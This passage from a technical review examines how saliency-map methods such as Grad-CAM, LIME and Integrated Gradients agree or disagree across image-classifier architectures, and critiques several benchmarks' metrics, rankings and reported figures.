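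The choice of layer may also have lowered agreement for Grad-CAM. In DenseNet161, the selected convolution produces only 48 of the 2,208 feature maps that reach the head. The others come from earlier layers, so the Grad-CAM map leaves them out. In the ResNets, the selected convolution comes just before the block adds its shortcut, so the map leaves out the shortcut's signal. Applying Grad-CAM to each network's complete final set of feature maps would make the comparison fairer.

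The team also pruned each network before making the saliency maps, deleting feature maps one at a time as long as this reduced the error on the images to be explained. For Barlow Twins, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.62 to 0.80. The saliency maps come from the pruned networks, while the accuracies in the table were measured before pruning. Repeating the comparison without pruning would show whether pruning increased the differences between the architectures' maps.

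Neither problem applies in the same way to pixel masking, which uses only the network's output. Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest that its correlations may be low because it assigns values pixel by pixel with little smoothing. That is doubtful for the largest squares, since the 65-pixel squares around two neighbouring pixels are almost identical and should give almost the same value. A better explanation may be that the networks react differently to the blank square itself. The comparison also used only one head per network, because masking is so slow. Although the average correlation was near zero, the masking maps correlated above 0.5 on some images.

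### What the VGG networks tracked

People's ratings of an image's authenticity and its technical quality correlate at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by measuring sharpness and contrast. To check for this, the team used a partial correlation, which removes whatever a linear fit to the quality ratings explains from both the human authenticity ratings and the network's predictions, then correlates what remains.

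Almost nothing remained for either VGG. Their predictions also correlated more strongly with quality (0.61 for VGG16 and 0.63 for VGG19) than with authenticity. The VGG maps may therefore differ because they correctly show different evidence, without any flaw in the saliency method or the metric.

The difference from the other networks is smaller than it sounds. DenseNet161's predictions also correlate more with quality (0.65) than with authenticity (0.63), and even Barlow Twins' correlation with authenticity is only 0.24 after correcting for quality. Some of that remaining correlation could still reflect quality, because the quality ratings are noisy and correcting for them can't remove its whole effect.

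VGGs also differ from the other networks in design, including their finer final grid and large fully connected layers. Training new heads on all six networks to predict quality would help separate the two explanations. If the other four networks' quality maps then resembled the VGGs' maps, the evidence would be the more likely cause, but if they still differed, the VGGs' design would be.

### Averaging the maps

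When networks produce different maps, the maps can be averaged. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, did this with LIME and SmoothGrad maps from more than 80 networks. On photographs of birds, the average matched the bird's outline better than any single network's map did. Networks with maps closer to the average also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation across 81 ImageNet networks of 0.81 for LIME and 0.78 for SmoothGrad.

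These results suggest that accurate networks all use the object, but the average depends on which networks are in the committee. If most members are accurate and closely related, an outlier such as AlexNet will be far from the average whichever parts of the photograph it uses. Li and colleagues tested this with 20 smaller committees and found that the networks' scores barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 with the original scores. But every committee contained the same 16 ResNets, which made up 44% to 62% of its members. Li and colleagues also square each patch's LIME coefficient before averaging, so a patch that counts strongly against "sparrow" looks as important as one that counts strongly for it.

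Averaging works best at reducing differences caused by randomness in training. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, 2021) found that on a set of credit applications, models with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. Combining models into ensembles doubled agreement on key measures, averaged over seven datasets. They also designed ensembles that give no answer unless a clear majority of members agree. In a ten-member ensemble with a 5% significance threshold, at least nine members must vote for the same class when only two classes get votes.

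One of their theorems shows that two classifiers can agree on every label and still have different saliency maps. The construction starts with any bounded function, whatever its gradients. Adding a large enough constant wherever the original classifier outputs "yes" makes the function positive there, and subtracting one wherever it outputs "no" makes the function negative there. The resulting classifier gives the same labels as the original everywhere, but away from the boundary its gradients are those of the arbitrary function. Requiring nine votes out of ten therefore makes the label reliable but doesn't guarantee anything about the saliency map.

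Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the 60 predicted ratings instead of the maps. The ensemble's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the human ones, compared with 0.64 for the best single network in that test. They then applied pixel masking to the ensemble and present this as different from averaging the maps. For pixel masking the two are the same, apart from any rescaling. If $f_j(x)$ is the rating from member $j$ and $x'$ is the image with a square covered, then

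$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j f_j(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j f_j(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big(f_j(x) - f_j(x')\big)$$

The left side is the ensemble's saliency value and the right side is the average of its members' values. The ensemble's predictions are better, but its map contains nothing beyond the average of its members' maps. Like the averaged maps of retrained copies, it explains the ensemble rather than any one member.

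Averaging can also hide what matters to individual networks. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) reports that the smoothed gradient maps of five networks varied considerably, and that some regions central to one network were less prominent in the ensemble's map. If nine networks rely on the bird and the tenth relies on the water, the water gets a tenth of its original weight in the average map. That map then matches the bird's outline better, but the tenth network is still as unreliable as before.

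Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the maps share. If the saliency method draws edges whatever the network has learned, 80 maps of the same edges average to a clean drawing of the edges. Running the same average over 80 networks with random weights would show how much of the match with the bird's outline comes from the photograph and the method. Mahlau and Nolde (2022) instead average several saliency methods on one network in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*. This addresses the faults of single methods and keeps the explanation tied to that network, but it can't show what other networks would use.

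Sometimes there is no single right map. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, argue that many images have more than one explanation for the label a classifier gives them, as with the bicycle that either wheel was enough to identify. If half the networks rely on one wheel and half on the other, the average map marks both at half strength, wrongly suggesting that the networks need both. A map of the standard deviation across networks would reveal the disagreement as high values on both wheels. One typical map from each group would show the two alternatives.

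## Whether rankings of methods and architectures carry over

Researchers often rank saliency methods and check whether the same one comes first on every network. This is a different question from whether the networks' maps agree. Suppose one network recognises dogs by the head and another by the tail. A method that marks the head for the first and the tail for the second could beat all its rivals on both, even though its two maps highlight none of the same pixels. An edge detector would produce the same map for any network, but it could do well in a deletion test on a network that relies on outlines and badly on one that relies on colour.

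### Consistency and sensitivity

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, ranked seven methods by two requirements. A map should stay the same when an image changes but the predicted class doesn't, and it should change when the predicted class does. They blurred, brightened, rotated or shifted each image, undid any rotation or shift in the new map $M'$, and compared it with the original map $M$:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{same class}}\mathrm{SSIM}(M,M'), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{new class}}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(M,M')\big)$$

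$N$ and $K$ are the numbers of pairs in each sum. The second sum also covers checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training, whenever a checkpoint predicts a different class from the finished network. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{sensitivity}\cdot\text{consistency}}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{consistency}}$$

COSE is 0 for a map that never changes, because it has no sensitivity, and for pure noise, because it has no consistency. But a method that ignores the prediction can still reach 50%. If its maps have an average SSIM of $s$ whether or not the class changes, its COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which peaks at 0.5. The seven methods averaged between 54.59% and 64.66%, so even the best is not far above 50%.

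Averaging the published scores over the team's five sets of images gives one figure for each method and architecture. Blur IG and Guided IG are variants of Integrated Gradients that follow other paths from the baseline to the image.

| COSE, % | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Blur IG | 60.7 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
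| LIME | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Guided IG | 50.6 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on three of the four architectures. It misses first place on ResNet50 because it ranks sixth, with a score of 44.0%, on a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Daroya and colleagues suggest that the broad regions it highlights miss the small details that distinguish species. Grad-CAM++ ranks second on ConvNeXt but last on ResNet50, so its rank on one convolutional network doesn't predict its rank on another.

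Daroya and colleagues also conclude that most methods explain transformers better than convolutional networks. The two transformers have a higher average score than the convolutional networks in 34 of the 35 combinations of method and image set. But much of that gap comes from ResNet50's low scores. ConvNeXt scores higher than both transformers with Grad-CAM++, and higher than Swin-T with Guided IG.

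The paper gives the constants in SSIM as 0.01 and 0.03, which are normally squared. If the software used them without squaring them, the earlier example's two smooth maps, which slope at right angles, would score about 0.98 on contrast and structure instead of 0.65. That would raise Grad-CAM's consistency and lower its sensitivity. The team got similar results with Pearson correlation in place of SSIM, so the constants probably don't determine the ranking.

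### Does the coarse grid explain Grad-CAM's lead?

Grad-CAM's lead is even clearer in the benchmark by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, who alter each image and keep only the pairs in which the original and altered images get the same predicted class. They average SSIM, the rescaled rank correlation and the top-100 IoU into one stability score. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scores 0.722, Integrated Gradients 0.457, GradientSHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses random sampling) 0.429 and LIME 0.332. Grad-CAM leads in all 12 combinations of three image sets and four architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16).

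Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the 7 × 7 grid keeps small changes from affecting the order of the pixels. Their treatment of rotated images probably adds to the effect, because they rotate images by 15 degrees but don't describe rotating the maps back. A feature 80 pixels from the centre moves by about 21 pixels, which is less than one 32-pixel cell of an enlarged Grad-CAM map but enough to separate two fine-grained maps completely. A method that correctly follows the feature therefore loses points, and loses more if its maps are sharp.

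The four methods rank in the same order on COCO, a set of everyday scenes, as on ImageNet. For COCO, the team replaced each network's last layer with a new one for 80 kinds of object, apparently without training it. If so, the maps explain scores that are close to arbitrary. The unchanged order then fits the idea that the ranking reflects how the methods build their maps rather than how well they explain a learned decision.

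Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that method matters more than architecture, because the gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients (0.21) is about twice the largest spread between architectures within one method (0.09). However, the figures for single architectures need checking. The lowest Grad-CAM score they mention for any architecture on ImageNet is 0.790, which can't be right if the average over all four architectures is 0.722.

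Coarse maps aren't always stable, since LIME's maps are coarse too, with about 100 patches per image, and LIME comes last. Better evidence comes from methods that share one grid. In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) applied several relatives of Grad-CAM to four networks, using a layer with a 7 × 7 grid in each. They zoomed in on part of an image, computed a new map, and measured its rank correlation with the same part of the original map.

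| Rank correlation after zooming in | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.669 | 0.593 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.908 | 0.886 | 0.634 | 0.459 |
| LayerCAM | 0.908 | 0.882 | 0.505 | 0.475 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.878 | 0.777 | 0.024 | 0.025 |

With the same number of cells everywhere, the correlations range from 0.02 to 0.91. The order of the methods also changes, with Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM leading on the two convolutional networks and Grad-CAM leading on the transformers.

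XGrad-CAM matches Grad-CAM on ResNet50 because its weighting has no effect there. It weights each cell's gradient by that cell's share of the feature map's total activation, but ResNet50 averages its last feature maps, so the gradient is the same in every cell. The same formula may cause the collapse on transformers. It divides by the total activation, which can be close to zero because the chosen transformer layers output both positive and negative values.

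The most stable method wasn't always the most accurate. Raatikainen and Rahtu also measured the share of each map's total value that fell inside the object's outline. On ViT-B/32, Grad-CAM was more stable than LayerCAM, but LayerCAM had the highest share, 30.6% compared with 26.7% for Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably contributes to its lead over Integrated Gradients, but can't fully explain it. To test this directly, one could average each Integrated Gradients map over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, enlarge the result as Grad-CAM does, and repeat the comparison. If Integrated Gradients then matched Grad-CAM, resolution would account for the lead.

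### Eleven methods on three networks

Grad-CAM doesn't win everywhere. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, ranked 11 methods on a ResNet-50, a ViT-Base and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They used ImageNet and ten sets of small medical images, and averaged each method's rank over six metrics:

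- Insertion and deletion work as in the earlier tests.
- PIC and AIC restore a blurred image region by region in the map's order. PIC tracks the network's confidence, and AIC tracks whether the label is right.
- Infidelity measures how badly the map predicts the change in output when noise alters the image.
- Sensitivity is the largest change in the map that small noise causes. Here low values are good, the opposite of sensitivity in COSE.

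The table gives average ranks, calculated from the paper's averages for each type of image, with all 11 image sets weighted equally. A method no better or worse than the others would average 6.

| Average rank (1 is best) | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4.58 | 6.94 | 6.00 |
| Plain gradient | 4.92 | 5.85 | 5.53 |
| Occlusion | 5.18 | 5.35 | 4.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.39 | 3.49 | 4.77 |

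These are the top four methods on ResNet-50, but their order there could easily be due to chance. If every rank were random, two methods' average ranks would typically differ by about 0.7, and SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differ by only 0.81. Grad-CAM's lead on ViT-Base and SmoothGrad's fall from ResNet-50 to ViT-Base are much too large to be due to chance.

Errors in the data may still affect the ranking. PIC and AIC measure different things, but their columns in the detailed results are identical to three decimals, so one is probably a copy of the other and the same scores count twice. The paper also gives two different sets of ranks for ImageNet. On CLIP, SmoothGrad has the best rank in one table, 2.83, but has 5.50 in the other, where a variant of Integrated Gradients is best with 3.33. Occlusion has a sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50, which is implausible because even faint noise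 should change the class score a little.

Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to training, but patch size could also explain some of them. They reason that both models share a design with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, but the ImageNet weights they list for ViT-Base use patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The Grad-CAM grid is therefore 14 × 14 cells for ViT-Base and 7 × 7 for CLIP.

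Grad-CAM's results show how much a ranking depends on the metric. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it has the best insertion score of the 11 methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, so inserting one restores a whole object quickly, but deleting one removes many pixels that hardly matter. Its sensitivity is the second worst, at 0.575 against 0.350 for Integrated Gradients. However, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found Grad-CAM much more stable than Integrated Gradients on the same architecture.

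Kowsar and colleagues measure stability by the largest change under small noise, while Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar average the similarity over larger alterations. The published formula for sensitivity also doesn't divide by the length of the map, so a broad map can have a worse value than a sparse one that changed by the same proportion, unless the software rescaled the maps.

### Disagreement between metrics and between settings

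Using more metrics doesn't necessarily make a ranking more dependable. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) introduced the LATEC benchmark, which tested 17 methods with 20 metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Their image models were a ResNet50, an EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer. They checked whether a method's ranks varied less from metric to metric than random ranks would. For occlusion, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM, this was true in only about 27% of cases.

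The metrics disagreed by about the same amount on all three architectures, but the rankings could still differ between architectures. If a method ranks 1st, 5th and 9th under three metrics on one network and 9th, 1st and 5th on another, the spread is identical but the method's rank has changed under every metric. LATEC's overall ranking can't show whether this happened, because Klein and colleagues average each metric's scores over the architectures before they rank the methods.

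Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, ranked first in LATEC. The same method, under the name GradientSHAP, ranked third of four in the stability benchmark by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, behind Grad-CAM. However, they gave it a single all-zero baseline, which removes most of what distinguishes it from Integrated Gradients. A method's rank in one benchmark may therefore not apply to another team's version of it.

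Coarse maps are at a disadvantage on LATEC's complexity metrics, which treat every pixel separately and favour maps with few salient pixels. A single smooth patch on a dog therefore counts as more complex than scattered dots. Klein and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive and think the metrics may suit only very small images.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested more directly whether rankings carry over, using Meta-Rank, a benchmark of eight methods, six convolutional networks and four sets of images. They removed either the most or the least salient pixels first and measured how much the network's performance fell. The ranking of the methods could differ greatly when the architecture, the images or the order of removal changed, but it stayed very consistent between checkpoints of one training run.

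Checkpoints from one run share much of their training history, so this consistency doesn't show that a network trained from scratch would give the same ranking. The ranking of methods also held when DenseNet-201 was retrained with five seeds, which is better evidence, though for a different kind of test.

The variation between settings may also not be due to architecture alone, because the study didn't test every network on every image set. It tested 13 pairs of network and image set, each with two orders of removal, for a total of 26 test cases. ResNet-50 was tested only on photographs of places, and EfficientNet and DenseNet-121 only on aerial images, so a difference between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 could be due to the images.

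To get one ranking from all the cases, Duan and colleagues count how often method $p$ places above method $q$. If $P$ is the share of cases in which it does, the gap between the two methods is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Winning 20 of 26 cases gives a gap of about 1.2, and winning 13 gives 0. The overall winner may still do badly on a particular architecture. If $p$ won all the cases except those with VGG-19, $q$ would be the better choice for somebody who uses VGG-19.

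### Which architecture has the most stable maps?

The same problem arises when researchers rank architectures. Elangovan and Ting trained a DenseNet201, a ResNet50V2 and an InceptionV3 to sort chest X-rays into five classes, training only the last layer at first and then the whole network. They compared maps from epoch 8, in the first phase, with maps from epoch 19, in the second, on images that all three networks had classified correctly at both epochs.

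| Method | Network | IoU | Pearson correlation | Centre shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.096 |
| | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.101 |
| | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.090 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 | 0.100 |
| | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 | 0.138 |
| | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 | 0.136 |

When stability is measured by IoU, InceptionV3 ranks first with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 ranks first with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting argue from this that no one can call a network's explanations stable without specifying the saliency method. The metric must be specified too, because IoU and Pearson correlation rank these networks in opposite orders.

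The reversal by IoU is also weaker than it looks. The averages in the table give more weight to rare classes, and tuberculosis, with 141 of the 3,354 test images, accounts for 52.8% of the total weight. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which is negligible on the paper's own scale, while DenseNet201's lead with Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.047 to 0.127. Within individual classes, the order of these two networks changes between the two methods only for pneumonia. For tuberculosis, InceptionV3 is ahead with both methods.

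The paper proposes a score that subtracts the variance between methods from a network's average stability. The paper reports scores of 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3, apparently calculated from the unweighted images. With the weighted figures in the table, InceptionV3 scores 0.706 and DenseNet201 0.694, so the recommended network depends on how the classes are weighted.

### Two methods that should almost agree

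InceptionV3's different results with the two methods are surprising, because the methods should give it nearly the same maps. Elangovan and Ting read its last block, whose feature maps a standard InceptionV3 averages straight away. Every cell of feature map $A^k$ then has the same gradient, $v_k/Z$, where $v_k$ is the effect of the map's average on the class score and $Z$ is the number of cells. LayerCAM gives

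$$\sum_k \frac{\max(v_k,0)}{Z}\,A^k_{ij}$$

If Grad-CAM++'s coefficients are all one half, as Lerma and Lucas found to be nearly true for VGG16, it gives

$$\sum_k \frac{\max(v_k,0)}{2}\,A^k_{ij}$$

The second map is the first multiplied by $Z/2$, and min-max normalisation removes that factor. The same argument applies to ResNet50, where Raatikainen and Rahtu found that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ had the same stability to three decimal places.

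The LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ maps should be proportional, so Elangovan and Ting's suggestion that InceptionV3's parallel paths respond differently to the two methods can't explain why the maps differ. More likely causes are the extreme coefficients that Grad-CAM++ sometimes produces or a fault in the software. Correlating the two methods' maps of the same X-ray, from the same InceptionV3, would show whether something like this happened.

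Fine-tuning also changed the three networks by different amounts. InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. A faithful method might well show larger changes in InceptionV3's maps because that network had more to learn, so DenseNet201's stable maps are not clear evidence of a better design. Comparing checkpoints with similar performance gains would be fairer.

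### The case for checking several methods

Elangovan and Ting answer three objections, one of which is that a single well-chosen method is enough. They reply that there are no agreed criteria for matching methods to architectures, and that a network can look stable with one method and unstable with another. The benchmarks support this reply, since the ranking of Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad reverses between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base.

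Another objection is that changes in the maps are harmless as long as predictions stay accurate. Elangovan and Ting answer that doctors need explanations they can trust, and that the maps in their study changed even on images the networks got right both times. They take this as a sign that the networks reorganised their reasoning. That may be so, but the change could also come from the saliency method, a doubt they raise in the same paper.

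They partly accept the objection that methods measure different things and should be expected to disagree, but they think this makes it more important to use several. That reasoning holds for general claims about stability, but not for somebody who only wants to know whether LayerCAM maps will stay stable after the next model update, since no other method matters to them. Agreement between two methods also doesn't show that either is faithful.

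Their most practical proposal is that companies seeking approval for a medical device should state which saliency method it uses, and repeat the validation if they change the method. Otherwise a regulator could approve a device with LayerCAM maps, and doctors could later see Grad-CAM++ maps that nobody had checked. This proposal doesn't depend on the reversed ranking.

The evidence for preferring DenseNet201 is much weaker. It comes from three convolutional networks, with no repeated training runs, and two closely related methods that use the same layer. Elangovan and Ting recommend using methods with different mathematical foundations, and leave perturbation methods, path methods such as Integrated Gradients, and vision transformers for future work. In the quantisation study by Rabbi and colleagues, EfficientNet-B0 had the least stable maps with both Grad-CAM and LIME. Those two methods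 have far less in common than LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, so their agreement is a stronger reason to suspect that the instability comes from the network.
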